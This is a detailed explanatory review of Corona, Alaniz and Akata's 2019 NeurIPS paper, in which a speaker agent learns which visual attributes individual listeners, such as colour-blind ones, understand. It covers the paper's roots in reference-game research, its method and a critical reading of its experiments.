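# "Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games" by Corona, Alaniz and Akata (NeurIPS 2019)

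## Why a speaker needs to know what its listener understands

*Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games*, by Corona, Alaniz and Akata (2019), is a machine-learning paper about describing images to listeners who do not all understand the same visual concepts. Suppose a speaker has to tell a listener which of two bird photographs to pick. Only one of the birds has a rufous (reddish-brown) belly, so for most people "rufous belly" identifies it. A colour-blind listener may have to guess. "Spotted belly" might separate the two birds less sharply, but this listener can see spots, so the speaker would do better to mention them. The speaker is not told what the listener understands and has to work it out from the listener's right and wrong guesses. The paper presents a program that learns to do this, and includes a test with colour-blind listeners.

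When the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Rodolfo Corona was at the University of California, Berkeley, Stephan Alaniz at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and Zeynep Akata at the University of Tübingen. They had done most of the work at the University of Amsterdam, and Corona and Alaniz contributed equally. Funding came from the European Research Council, the German research foundation DFG and the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. A Fulbright grant also supported Corona. The conference listing gives his surname as Corona Rodriguez and includes the keywords "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency" and "Applications".

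### Reference games and where they come from

*From partners to populations* (2021), a study of how people settle on shared words, describes the basic reference game, in which a speaker has to get a listener to pick the item the speaker means from a set. Corona and colleagues use two images, the target and a "confounder", and let the speaker describe the target with a single attribute, a nameable visual property such as "red beak".

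The abstract version of the game comes from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. Lewis wanted to defend the idea of conventions of meaning against W. V. Quine's attacks, and he began with very small cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code: one lantern in the church tower if the British come by land, two if by sea. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) lays out the model. The sender can see the state of the world but can only produce signs, while the receiver sees only the signs but can act. The sender follows a rule from states to signs and the receiver follows a rule from signs to acts. Their payoffs depend on whether the act suits the state. The lantern code is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own rule alone. But an equilibrium can also be a useless code, in which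 the sender hangs the same lanterns whatever happens and the receiver takes whatever precaution is best overall.

A picture game fits this scheme, with the target picture as the state, the description as the sign and the listener's choice as the act. Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) call the picture game in *clembench*, their collection of games for testing language models, "a simple Lewis Signalling Game".

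Lewis assumed that the speaker and listener want the same outcome, choose rationally and share a good deal of knowledge. Brian Skyrms later dropped the assumptions of rationality and common knowledge and showed that natural selection could still produce signalling. Planer and Godfrey-Smith add that trial-and-error learning by individuals can also keep signalling stable. The speaker in the 2019 paper learns by trial and error too, but its listeners follow fixed rules, so only the speaker can adapt. The speaker also has many different listeners, and a sign that works with one may fail with the next.

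Psychologists were already running such games with people in the 1960s. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) adapted a task they credit to Krauss and Glucksberg. They seated two students on either side of an opaque screen, each with the same twelve cards of abstract tangram figures. One student, the director, had the cards in the target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange theirs the same way, quickly and accurately. The pairs went through the same figures six times and, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) recount, could talk as much as they needed. According to *From partners to populations*, the best-known result of such repeated games is that messages become much shorter over the rounds. Researchers still use the format. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), a speaker model and a listener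 model play repeated rounds over the same images.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that speaker and addressee work together to refer to something. The speaker presents a phrase, and the addressee either accepts it, often just by letting the conversation continue, or asks a question such as "Which one?" The listeners in the 2019 paper cannot reply like this. A colour-blind listener cannot say "I can't see that", and the speaker learns only whether the guess was right.

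The idea that a description should suit its hearer is older than the machine-learning work. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, point out that someone can gesture at an empty chair, say "That woman is named Veronica", and be confident that everyone who saw her sitting there will understand. Anyone who came in later won't know who is meant. They call this fitting of utterances to their hearers audience design. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing ideas about reference*, quote an earlier, related maxim from the philosopher Paul Grice, that a speaker should be as informative as the exchange requires and no more. A speaker cannot apply this maxim by looking at the pictures alone because, as the bird example shows, how informative "rufous belly" is depends on who hears it.

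Computational linguists turned some of this into equations. In the "rational speech acts" approach, which Zarrieß and Schlangen (2019), in *Know What You Don't Know*, summarise, a literal speaker $S_0(u|r)$ gives the probability of saying $u$ about an object $r$. A listener then reasons backwards from the words to the object:

$$L_0(r|u) \propto S_0(u|r)\,P(r)$$

A pragmatic speaker, in turn, prefers words that would lead this listener to the right object:

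$$S_1(u|r) \propto L_0(r|u)\,P(u)$$

The listener in these equations is a step in the speaker's own calculation, not a second agent. The equations do not allow for a partner who understands fewer words than the speaker expects.

Zarrieß and Schlangen applied the approach to nearly the reverse of the colour-blind problem. Their speaker is the one lacking knowledge, because it has to refer to an object of a kind it never saw in training, such as a bus. They give the imagined listener a probability distribution over the object's category $c$ and score a word by $\sum_c P(c|r)\,P(u|c)$. Suppose there are three possible categories and two words. "Left" has probability 1/2 for every category, while "bus" has probability 9/10 for buses and 1/10 for each of the others. If all three categories are equally likely, "left" scores 0.5 and "bus" about 0.37, so the speaker chooses the more cautious word.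 If the speaker is fairly sure that it is looking at a bus, "bus" scores higher.

In their tests, the pragmatic speaker used fewer wrong names. The share of descriptions with a wrong object name fell from 61% to 48% when cats were the unknown category, and from 40% to 17% when bottles were. It is less clear whether this helped the listener. Accuracy rose for five of six categories when the target stood among objects of similar kinds, but for only three of six when it stood among the other objects in its own image. The listener in these tests had access to the true categories, as a stand-in for a person who knows more than the machine. In Corona and colleagues' game, the listener may instead lack the concept, and listeners differ in which concepts they lack.

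### The gap in explainable AI

Corona and colleagues' practical motivation comes from explainable AI, the research field concerned with systems that show or justify the reasons for their decisions. They write that such a system can earn a user's trust by making its reasoning transparent or by justifying its decisions in terms that people can interpret. Either way, they argue, an explanation could make sense to some users and not to others. For example, if a bird-recognition program always cited plumage colour, its justification could be sound but impossible for some users to check. To the best of their knowledge, nobody in the field had built a system that explicitly reasoned about the user's understanding while it generated an explanation.

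Fixing this is harder than it sounds, for two reasons. The system normally can't observe a user's thoughts, so it can infer understanding only from what the user does. People also see with eyes and machines with digital cameras, and the two may disagree about a picture even when they share a vocabulary. The reference game is a testbed for both difficulties. Naming an attribute that singles out an image is much simpler than giving a real explanation, because it doesn't give a reason for anything, but the game does produce a clear right or wrong answer every time the speaker misjudges its partner.

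### Earlier work on modelling other agents

The rest of this report uses some machine-learning terms. An image network turns an image's pixels into numbers that describe its content. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary; the LSTM (long short-term memory) is a common type. A reward is a number that scores how well an action turned out. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and reinforcement learning adjusts that rule to collect more reward. Meta-learning trains a system on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly.

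The closest earlier work is *Machine Theory of Mind*, by Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018). "Theory of mind", which the paper traces to Premack and Woodruff (1978), is psychologists' term for the human ability to represent other people's mental states, such as their desires, beliefs and intentions. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network, the ToMnet, to do something similar for artificial agents that move around small grids with walls and objects. Given some past episodes of a new agent, the network predicts what that agent will do next. It compresses the episodes into a vector, the agent embedding, which represents what distinguishes that agent from the others, while the network's trained weights hold what the agents have in common. This is meta-learning, with each new agent as a new task. The ToMnet also passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, which child psychologists use to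 check whether someone recognises that another person can hold a false belief.

The agents and grids varied in these experiments, but the observer always watched without influencing what it saw. Corona and colleagues kept the embedding but made the learner the speaker, so its choice of attribute determines what it learns about the listener. They also wanted the embedding to record which concepts a listener understands, whereas the ToMnet's embedding records how an agent behaves in general. Research on machine theory of mind has since moved largely to language models. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) lists nine benchmarks for it, and the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) are devoted to the subject.

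An observer can draw the wrong conclusion about an agent that always does the same thing. *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe* (Shu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that crosses a room through the only gap in a wall. A passive observer may conclude that the agent likes that route, when it is taking the shortest path. The paper's learner can remove a block from the wall and see what the agent does. Its reward is the squared change in its own summary $m$ of the other agent, $\lVert m^t - m^{t-1}\rVert^2$, so it is rewarded for any intervention that brings out new behaviour. On layouts and inputs that it had not seen in training, it predicted the other agent's actions much better than the ToMnet did. The other agent still followed the same hand-written rules in these tests, though its goal varied in one of the four tasks. The speaker in the 2019 paper also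 probes, by trying out attributes, but it faces a new listener in each series of games as well as new images.

Shu and Tian (2018), in *M3RL*, did work with a varied population. They trained a manager to assign jobs and bonuses to self-interested workers without being given their skills or preferences. The manager tells workers apart by recording how often each one finishes a given job for a given bonus. Corona and colleagues object that this assumes the manager can identify each worker and has a large number of interactions to learn from. The objection is fair, but the manager can also adapt to new workers. After training on a population of 40, it adapted well in tests with new ones, even when three quarters of the team was replaced every 2,000 episodes, though that is far more interaction than one could expect from a person who wants an explanation.

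In all of these studies a machine models someone else, but *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) tested how well people can model a machine. The machine was a fixed program that answered questions about images, with quirks such as naming a dominant colour in the picture when asked about a small object. People predicted its exact answers 21% of the time without feedback, and 51% of the time after 50 practice examples with immediate feedback. They also got better at predicting whether the program would answer correctly, from about 63% to 76%. Adding explanations, either the program's confidence scores or maps of the image regions that had most influenced its answer, produced no statistically significant gain over feedback alone. Only fourteen people saw each type of explanation in each task, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it gives some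 reason to doubt that an explanation is useful just because it is available, and Corona and colleagues cite it as work on what affects users' ability to understand a model's decisions. People did all the adapting in that experiment, whereas the 2019 paper has the machine adapt to its listener.

Finally, Corona and colleagues distinguish their work from research on emergent language, where agents start without a shared code and have to invent one to communicate their goals. These studies focus on the code, and their agents usually have much the same abilities. Some involve populations, but the agents either share one policy or are all equally able to understand the relevant concepts, and the tasks do not use real images. Many of the systems also pass gradients, the error signals that adjust a network during training, from one agent to the other, which a machine cannot do with a human listener.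 Corona and colleagues let their agents observe only each other's behaviour and give them a code in advance. Every attribute the speaker sends arrives intact, but listeners differ in whether they can use it.

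## How the game, the listeners and the speaker work

The speaker plays a sequence of games, called episodes, with one listener before moving on to the next. In each episode, the speaker gives one description and the listener makes one guess. Corona and colleagues draw each listener at random from a large population and don't tell the speaker which one it has. The speaker can probe the listener during the first $N$ episodes, which are practice. The $M$ evaluation episodes that follow test what the speaker has learned.

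### One game, step by step

Speaker and listener see the same two images. The speaker takes one as the target, and the other is the confounder. Each agent then runs both images through its perceptual module, which works in two stages. A convolutional network (CNN), a common type of image network, reduces the picture to general visual features, and a function $f$ turns these into attribute scores:

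$$\phi(x) = f(\text{CNN}(x)), \qquad \phi(x) \in [0,1]^{|A|}$$

The module gives each image $|A|$ scores between 0 and 1, one for each attribute in the set $A$. A photograph of a crow might get 0.95 for "black wing" and 0.02 for "red beak".

The speaker now names only one attribute. It can't combine two attributes or say that the target lacks one. The listener compares the two images on that attribute and picks one. The reward is +1 if it picks the target and −1 otherwise. Random guessing therefore earns 0 on average, and an average reward of 0.5 means the listener is right 75% of the time.

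The speaker has its own perceptual module, $\phi_S$, and all listeners share another, $\phi_L$. In most of the experiments the two are identical, so the speaker has the same scores as the listener and only has to find out which of them this listener can use.

### The listeners

Corona and colleagues start from the idea that someone who understands an attribute can see fine differences in it. A person with a poor grasp of "red" might not be able to tell the red of a tomato from the red of a cherry, but could still tell a fire truck from water. The listener's rule works the same way. When it hears attribute $a$, it subtracts the confounder's score from the target's:

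$$z^a = \phi_L^a(x_t) - \phi_L^a(x_c)$$

Each listener has two fixed numbers for every attribute, a threshold $\delta$ and a probability $p$. If the size of the difference, $|z^a|$, is below $\delta$, the listener guesses at random. If it is at or above $\delta$, the listener makes a "rational" guess with probability $p$ and a random one with probability $1-p$. A rational guess is the image with the higher score for the attribute. Random guesses contribute nothing on average, so the expected reward is

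$$E[r] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |z^a| < \delta \\ p & \text{if } z^a \geq \delta \\ -p & \text{if } z^a \leq -\delta \end{cases}$$

The last line covers the case where the speaker mistakenly names an attribute that the confounder shows more strongly than the target. A listener who understands that attribute perfectly will then pick the wrong image every time.

A listener either understands an attribute, in which case $\delta$ is small and $p$ is 1, or doesn't, in which case $\delta$ is high and $p$ is below 1. The paper doesn't give the exact values, which are in its released code, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a listener understands shapes but not colours, and that $\delta$ is 0.1 for the attributes it understands, while $\delta$ is 0.6 and $p$ is 0.5 for those it doesn't.

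| Attribute named | Difference $z$ | What the listener does | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.5 | Guesses at random, since 0.5 is below 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape | 0.2 | Picks the target, since 0.2 is above 0.1 | +1 |
| Colour | 0.7 | Follows the scores half the time, otherwise guesses | +0.5 |
| Shape | 0.05 | Guesses at random, since 0.05 is below 0.1 | 0 |

Suppose the speaker can choose between a colour difference of 0.5 and a shape difference of 0.2. Colour separates the images better, but shape is the better message for this listener. The lower two rows show why colour should stay in the vocabulary. If the shapes are nearly the same and the colours very different, colour still works better, even with a colour-blind listener. So the speaker has to base its choice on both its information about the listener and the pair of images.

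Listeners are grouped into clusters, 25 in most experiments. Each cluster sets how likely its members are to understand each attribute, so two listeners from the same cluster tend to have the same gaps but are not copies of each other. If every listener had its own random set of gaps, the speaker would have to test each attribute separately. At test time the speaker meets new listeners from the same clusters it trained with.

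In the published NeurIPS reviews, Reviewer 2 described the listeners as having randomly corrupted perception. In the formulas, the corruption comes after perception. Every listener gets the same clean scores from $\phi_L$, and the threshold and the coin toss then limit how it uses them. A colour-blind listener gets accurate scores for "rufous belly" but can't act on them unless they differ greatly between the images. The speaker sees only the listener's behaviour, so it can't distinguish this from poor eyesight or an unfamiliar concept. The model's notion of understanding is still thin, because a listener who understands "red beak" can sort pictures by it, but nothing in the model corresponds to knowing anything else about red beaks.

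### What one guess reveals

Some arithmetic shows how much the speaker could learn from the listener's guesses. Keep the invented thresholds and suppose that the target leads by 0.3 on the attribute. A listener who understands it will certainly be right, and one who doesn't will be right half the time. If both cases are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the following probability that the listener understands the attribute after one correct guess:

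$$\frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac23$$

A second correct guess on a similar pair raises the probability that the listener understands the attribute to 4/5, and $n$ correct guesses in a row raise it to $2^n/(2^n+1)$. One wrong guess reduces it to zero, because a listener who understood the attribute could not have guessed wrong.

This only holds when the difference is moderate. If the difference is 0.7, even a listener who doesn't understand the attribute will be right 75% of the time, so a correct guess raises the probability that the listener understands it only to 4/7. If the difference is 0.05, every listener guesses at random and the speaker learns nothing. The best test is a pair that only listeners who understand the attribute can tell apart.

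Clusters let the speaker use what it learns about one attribute to predict whether the listener understands another. In an example, again with invented numbers, two clusters are equally common. Members of the colour-blind cluster fail to understand any given colour attribute with probability 0.9, and members of the other cluster with probability 0.1. Before the first game, there is a 50% chance that the listener doesn't understand "yellow feet". If the listener then gets "red beak" wrong on a pair with a middling difference, the probability that it belongs to the colour-blind cluster rises from 50% to 90%. The probability that it doesn't understand "yellow feet" rises to 82%, though the speaker has never tried that attribute. A correct guess on "red beak" would have changed the probability for "yellow feet" less, lowering it from 50% to about 39%.

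The speaker has to learn something equivalent to this calculation by playing many games with many listeners, because it isn't given the thresholds, the clusters or Bayes' rule.

### How the speaker stores what it has learned

After each game the speaker turns the result into a vector $o_k$ with one position per attribute. Every position is zero except that of the attribute it has just used, which holds the reward. In a tutorial on Corona and colleagues' game at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2020, Akata used a colour-blind listener and the attributes "red beak", "cone beak" and "yellow feet". With only these three, a wrong guess on "red beak" would give $(-1, 0, 0)$, and a right guess on "cone beak" would give $(0, 1, 0)$. An LSTM then combines the new result with its running summary:

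$$h_k = \text{LSTM}(h_{k-1}, o_k)$$

This summary, $h_k$, is the agent embedding. It changes after every game, while the LSTM's trained weights stay the same. As in Rabinowitz and colleagues' network, the weights can encode what the population has in common, for example that a listener who has trouble with one colour usually has trouble with others.

The input vector contains the attribute and the result but not the images. A wrong guess on "red beak" therefore produces the same vector whether the beaks were obviously different, almost identical, or redder on the confounder. Only the first case counts against the listener. If the confounder's beak was clearly redder, the wrong guess even suggests that the listener understands the attribute.

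How much this matters depends on how the speaker chooses attributes. If it mostly names attributes on which the target scores much higher than the confounder, wrong guesses will mostly reflect a gap in the listener's understanding. A speaker that picks attributes at random will often name one that fits the confounder better, and will then record a failure for a listener that applied the attribute correctly. Adding the speaker's own estimate of $z$ to the input would remove most of the ambiguity, at least when both sides have the same perceptual module. When their modules differ, the speaker may measure a difference of 0.2 where the listener's scores differ by only 0.05, and it will still be hard to tell whether the listener doesn't understand the attribute or just perceives the images differently.

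### How the speaker chooses an attribute

To choose, the speaker combines the image pair with the embedding into one vector, the state:

$$s_k = \left[\phi_S(x_t^k) - \phi_S(x_c^k);\; h_{k-1}\right]$$

The semicolon means that the second list of numbers follows the first. Corona and colleagues print $h_k$ in this formula, but $h_k$ already includes the result of game $k$, which isn't known until after the speaker chooses. They must mean $h_{k-1}$, which the caption of their overview figure uses.

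A small network, the value function $V(s_k, a)$, takes the state and estimates the reward for using attribute $a$. Training compares this estimate with the actual reward in every game of the sequence, practice and evaluation alike, and reduces the mean squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \frac{1}{N+M}\sum_{k=1}^{N+M}\left(V(s_k,a_k)-r_k\right)^2$$

Squared error is smallest on average when the estimate equals the mean, so a well-trained $V$ approaches the expected reward. With a perfect embedding, it would reproduce the last column of the table above. Because $V$ depends on the embedding, training $V$ also trains the embedding to record what the listener understands.

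In evaluation games, every speaker that uses $V$ names the attribute with the highest estimate. That would be short-sighted in practice games, because once the speaker knows that a listener understands "cone beak", it can win by naming it again but learns nothing from doing so. The paper presents two learned ways of choosing which attribute to name during practice.

The epsilon-greedy policy is the simpler one. With a small probability $\epsilon$, the speaker names a random attribute. Otherwise, it names the one with the highest value under $V$. The speaker still learns from these greedy choices, because a wrong guess on a promising attribute is strong evidence about the listener. The random choices test attributes it would otherwise never try.

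For the active policy the authors train a second network, $\pi_S$, only to ask good questions. It gives every attribute a probability, and during practice the speaker draws its attributes from these probabilities. Wins in practice earn this network nothing. Its reward depends on how accurate $V$ turns out to be in the evaluation games afterwards:

$$R = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k \in \text{evaluation}}\left(V(s_k,a_k)-r_k\right)^2$$

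In this game, rewarding accurate predictions is closely related to rewarding correct guesses, though two of the reviewers wanted to see the latter tested. Suppose that the speaker has learned little from practice, and the best attribute it can find has a 75% chance of success. The best estimate is then 0.5, and the average squared error is 0.75 even though the estimate is right. If the speaker has found an attribute that the listener certainly understands, $V$ can predict 1, the listener picks the target and the error is zero. $V$ could also be accurate by correctly predicting failures, but the speaker names the attribute with the highest estimate, so it will seldom choose one that it expects to fail.

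The training method is policy gradient, a standard technique in reinforcement learning that makes choices more or less likely according to the reward that followed. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} -R\,\log \pi_S(s_k,a_k)$$

$R$ is never above zero, so as written each update makes the attributes from the practice games less likely, slightly if the evaluation games went as $V$ predicted and strongly if they didn't. Over many sequences, the better questions end up more likely than the worse ones. All the practice games in a sequence share a single value of $R$, so if only one question out of twenty was useful, the network can't tell which one from that sequence alone. It has to learn this by averaging over many sequences.

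Because $R$ depends on $V$, an update meant for $\pi_S$ could in principle raise $R$ by changing $V$ itself. Blocking gradients through $V$ while training the active policy prevents this, so $\pi_S$ can improve its reward only by asking better questions, and $V$ learns only from its own loss.

### Can people read the speaker's model of a listener?

Corona and colleagues want $V$ to lead to good choices, and they argue that it also lets people see directly what a listener understands. This is partly true, because $V$ produces one estimate for each named attribute, whereas the embedding is a list of unlabelled numbers. Someone who saw 0.0 beside "red beak" and 0.9 beside "cone beak" could guess that the listener has trouble with colour.

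$V$ estimates whether an attribute will work for this listener on this pair of images, so a low value could reflect either the listener or the images. In the table above, the expected reward is 0 for a colour the listener can't use and also 0 for a shape it understands perfectly, because the shapes in that pair are nearly the same. One could separate the two causes by keeping the image pair fixed and either swapping in the embeddings of different listeners or comparing the estimates before and after practice. Any change would then come from what the speaker has learned about the listener. This is not hard to do, but it is an extra step that the word "directly" leaves out.

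The low estimates are probably also less reliable than the high ones. $V$ gets feedback only on attributes that the speaker names, and in evaluation the speaker always names the one with the highest estimate, so $V$ learns about poor choices mostly from practice. Yet someone who wants to know what a listener fails to understand would look at the low estimates. $V$ is also a neural network, so a person who sees 0.0 beside "red beak" can't tell from that number which earlier guesses produced it.

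### The fixed vocabulary

The labels are readable only because the authors supply the vocabulary, along with error-free messages and a single rule for all listeners. They do this because a wrong guess would otherwise be hard to interpret. The listener might have misunderstood the game, the language or the concept, and the authors want to study only how well it understands the concept.

Reviewer 3 of Corona and colleagues' submission questioned whether the code that agents develop, the focus of emergent-language research, is independent of how they model their partners. The reviewer suggested that the authors could have built on existing games in which agents learn to communicate, and asked whether they had any reason not to, apart from avoiding another source of randomness. The reviewer later wrote that the authors' reply had settled the concerns about how the paper relates to such work.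 In the published version, the authors say they assume a given code in order to test agent modelling in isolation, and they name learned communication as a direction for future work.

Using a fixed code with reliable messages seems the right experimental design, because the inference from a single wrong guess depends on it. If one message in ten got lost and the listener then guessed at random, a wrong guess would no longer rule out that the listener understands the attribute, though the probability that it does would still fall from 50% to about 9%. That much noise would only slow the speaker down. A code that was still changing during training would be worse, since a wrong guess could mean either that the listener lacks the concept or that the two agents haven't yet settled on a word for it. Learned codes also need not follow human concepts. *How agents see things* (2018) examined agents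 that had developed their own code in a similar picture game. It found that they communicated successfully, and that their visual representations matched each other almost perfectly but did not capture the conceptual properties of the pictured objects. With a code like that, $V$ would have no readable labels.

The reviewer's doubt matters more when the listener is a person. People describing things to each other often have to agree on what to call something while they are still working out what the other person sees in it, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students did with tangram figures. A beginning bird-watcher may see a reddish-brown belly clearly but not know the word "rufous". In the reference game, it doesn't matter whether the listener can't see the colour or doesn't know the word, because the speaker should avoid the attribute either way. But an explanation system that treated the beginner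 as colour-blind would stop mentioning colour, when it only needed to say "reddish-brown".

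## What the experiments found and what they leave untested

Corona and colleagues tested the speaker on three public image collections with attribute labels. Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) has 85 attributes, the SUN Attribute database of scenes has 102, and the bird collection CUB has 312. In most experiments, the population has 25 clusters of 100 listeners each.

The experiments use two image networks as perceptual modules. The first, called ALE in the paper, is a ResNet-152 with a final stage from an earlier attribute-prediction method that Akata helped develop. The second, PNAS, is a PNASNet-5 with an attribute classifier on top. Both learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before being trained on attributes.

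All results come from images and listeners that the speaker did not train on. For AwA2, Corona and colleagues made their own split, in which every kind of animal appears in both training and test, so the test uses new pictures of familiar animals. Each curve averages three runs with different random seeds, and the band around it shows one standard deviation. Three runs is few, and the paper reports no significance tests, so the word "significantly" in the paper refers only to a gap between curves. The gaps seem to have been large, since Reviewer 2 of the submission wrote that the proposed speakers "drastically outperform some dumb baselines".

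### Five ways of choosing an attribute

The main experiment compares the two learned policies with three simpler speakers. It measures the average reward after different numbers of practice games.

| Speaker | Practice games | Evaluation games |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | Names a random attribute | Names a random attribute |
| Reactive | Keeps one random attribute until a guess is wrong, then switches to another | Does the same |
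| Random sampling | Names a random attribute | Names the attribute with the highest $V$ |
| Epsilon-greedy | Usually names the attribute with the highest $V$, sometimes a random one | Names the attribute with the highest $V$ |
| Active | Draws attributes from the trained policy $\pi_S$ | Names the attribute with the highest $V$ |

The epsilon-greedy and active speakers both outperform the reactive speaker. According to the paper, they also identify the attributes a listener misunderstands within the first 20 games, at least five times faster than random sampling. The authors expect all three speakers that use $V$ to perform equally well after enough games, because by then each will have learned everything about the listener.

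Corona and colleagues include the reactive speaker to rule out the possibility that the LSTM only records which attributes worked and which did not, without representing what the listener understands. They take the LSTM-based speaker's better performance as a sign that the embedding contains more than this record.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the reactive speaker chooses its attribute without looking at the images, according to both the paper and Akata's tutorial slides. Suppose it chooses "red beak" with a listener who understands red beaks perfectly. In half of all random pairs, the confounder has the redder beak and the listener picks the wrong image, so wins and losses cancel out. The same happens with every attribute and every listener, provided that either image in a pair is equally likely to be the target. The reactive speaker should therefore earn no more than the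 random agent on average, and a speaker that looked at the images but remembered nothing could beat it.

A stronger but still simple baseline would keep track of which attributes had failed with a listener and, from the rest, name the one that best separated the two images. The paper includes no such speaker, so this experiment can't show whether the learned speakers do anything more sophisticated than that.

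The speakers' speed is better evidence. In 20 games a speaker can try at most 20 attributes, which is about 6% of the CUB vocabulary and less than a quarter of AwA2's. If it knows by then which attributes the listener misunderstands, it must have inferred most of them from the few it tried, which a tally can't do. But the experiments measure reward, and a speaker can earn a high reward without knowing all of the listener's gaps, because it only needs to find one attribute that works for each pair of images.

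The comparison with random sampling is easier to interpret. That speaker also has an embedding and follows $V$ in the evaluation games, so its slower progress must come from the attributes it tries in the practice games. Corona and colleagues conclude that encouraging a speaker to seek information helps, but only the active speaker gets this encouragement, and the epsilon-greedy speaker performs almost exactly as well. A simpler explanation is that the attributes the epsilon-greedy speaker names to win also test the listener better than random ones do.

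### Playing without the agent embedding

The next experiment tests the effect of removing the speaker's memory. For each dataset and each perceptual module, Corona, Alaniz and Akata trained one epsilon-greedy speaker with the agent embedding and another with a vector of zeros in its place. The speaker with the embedding did better in all six comparisons, and its reward rose over the sequence of games.

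The speaker without an embedding is a much stronger baseline than the reactive one. It sees both images, so it can name an attribute that separates them, and it can learn in training which attributes work for the average listener. It lacks only a record of its current listener's guesses. Random pairs don't get easier as a sequence goes on, and the trained weights stay fixed during testing, so if the reward of the speaker with an embedding rises, the rise has to come from that record. The experiment therefore rules out that this speaker succeeds just by describing images well.

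Better performance doesn't show what the memory contains, since a list of failed words would help too. Corona and colleagues say that it does not necessarily mean the speaker has an informative model of the listener, so they also tested the embeddings.

### Do similar listeners get similar embeddings?

For this test, the trained speakers played about 50,000 sequences on the test images. The authors then sorted the resulting embeddings into 25 groups using K-means, a standard algorithm that puts nearby points into a chosen number of groups. If the embeddings record patterns of understanding, these groups should resemble the 25 real listener clusters.

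To compare the two groupings, the authors used a measure called variation of information. Meilă, in *Comparing Clusterings by the Variation of Information* (2003), defines it as the information lost and gained in changing from one grouping to the other:

$$VI(C,C') = H(C) + H(C') - 2I(C,C')$$

Here $C$ is the real grouping and $C'$ the one from the embeddings. The entropy $H$ is the average information needed to specify a listener's group. The mutual information $I$ is how much a listener's group in one grouping reveals about its group in the other. Lower scores are better.

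Take four listeners. A and B are colour-blind, while C and D have trouble with shapes. The real grouping is AB and CD, which has an entropy of 1 bit.

| Grouping from the embeddings | $H(C')$ | $I(C,C')$ | $VI$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB, CD | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AB, C, D | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ABCD | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AC, BD | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Identical groupings score 0. Splitting C from D adds only half a bit, because you can still tell from the groups who is colour-blind. The last grouping mixes the two kinds of listener evenly and gets the worst score.

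With 25 groups of equal size, each grouping has an entropy of $\log_2 25$, or about 4.64 bits, so two unrelated groupings score about 9.3 bits. The worst score depends on the number of groups, and with five equal groups it would be only 4.6 bits. Meilă (2005), in *Comparing Clusterings*, proved that a measure with a fixed upper limit must lack some of the consistency with which variation of information treats splitting and merging groups.

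The embeddings of every speaker tested gave better scores than random grouping. Random sampling again took many more practice games than the epsilon-greedy and active policies to reach its final level. Corona and colleagues conclude that the speaker groups listeners much as the real clusters do, and so represents general kinds of listener as well as remembering past games.

A grouping can beat random grouping on this measure without being informative. In the small example, putting everyone into one group scores 1 bit and the evenly mixed grouping scores 2, though neither reveals anything about the listeners. With 25 real clusters, a single large group would score 4.64 bits, half the score of a random grouping. K-means could score between those two values if it put most embeddings into a few large groups. A score below 4.64 bits would show that the grouping carries some information about the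 real clusters, because an uninformative grouping can't score that low. The slower progress of random sampling does suggest that the scores reflect what the speaker has learned.

A simple tally of each listener's right and wrong guesses might pass the same test. Listeners from one cluster tend to fail on the same attributes, so their tallies will also look alike, at least after many games. Running K-means on those tallies would show how much the LSTM adds. One could also test the speaker's inferences directly by checking whether, after a colour-blind listener fails on "red beak", $V$ also falls for "yellow feet", which the speaker has never tried with this listener. If it does, for the same pair of images, the speaker is using a pattern of understanding that no list of past results contains. The paper doesn't report this test, which would need no new training.

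### The colour-blind listener

The paper comes closest to such a test in a set of example games. Corona, Alaniz and Akata trained an epsilon-greedy speaker on CUB with only five listener clusters, one for each type of attribute in the dataset: colour, shape, size, pattern and length. Listeners in each cluster have a generally poor understanding of one type. The paper shows games 1, 10 and 100 with listeners from the colour cluster.

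In game 1, the speaker names colours that distinguish the birds very well, such as "brown back" and "rufous belly", but the listener picks the wrong bird. By game 10, the speaker sometimes chooses a pattern over a colour, such as a spotted belly over orange legs. By game 100, it almost always avoids colour and mentions features such as a duck-like shape or an eyebrow (the stripe above a bird's eye).

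Game 10 is the most interesting of these because the speaker has only nine earlier results to learn from, and CUB lists the colours of many separate body parts. If the speaker already avoids colours it has never tried, it has learned something about colour in general. By game 100, it could behave in much the same way by keeping a tally of past results. But these are only a few examples, chosen to show the speaker losing its first game, and even at game 10 the change appears with only some of the listeners. A count of how often the speaker named untried colours at each stage, with colour-blind and other listeners, would have been much stronger evidence.

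The speaker probably does more than record which words worked, given these examples and its speed, but none of the five experiments tests this separately.

The five clusters also make this an easy case, because each matches one type of attribute. The speaker trained with many colour-blind listeners, so it has to recognise a weakness that appeared in training rather than discover a new one.

### When speaker and listener see differently

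In the earlier experiments, the speaker and listener had identical attribute scores for every image. In the remaining experiment, the speaker used ALE and the listeners used PNAS. Corona, Alaniz and Akata compared an epsilon-greedy speaker with one that names random attributes.

Performance fell sharply, but the epsilon-greedy speaker still did much better than the random one. It also improved as it played more games with a listener, especially on AwA2.

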